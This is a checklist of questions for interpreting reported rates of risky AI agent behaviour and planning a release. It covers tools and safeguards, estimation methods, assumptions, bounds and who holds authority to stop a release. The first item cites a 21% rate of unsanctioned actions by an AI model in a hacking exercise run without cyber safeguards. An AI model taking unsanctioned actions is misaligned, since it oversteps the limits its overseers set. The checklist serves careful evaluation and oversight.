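- Which tools, permissions and safeguards did the agent have? Claude Mythos 5's 21% rate of unsanctioned actions in the UK institute's hacking exercise isn't a rate for ordinary use, because, as Anthropic notes, the test ran without the cyber safeguards that general release models have.
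- If the number comes from an estimate or a forecast, what is the lowest rate at which anyone has checked the method against direct counts, and on what kind of task?
- Which parts of the calculation are assumptions, and what happens to the bound if each is wrong by a factor of ten?
- How many events does the bound allow at the planned volume, and who has the authority to stop the release when the first warning sign appears?
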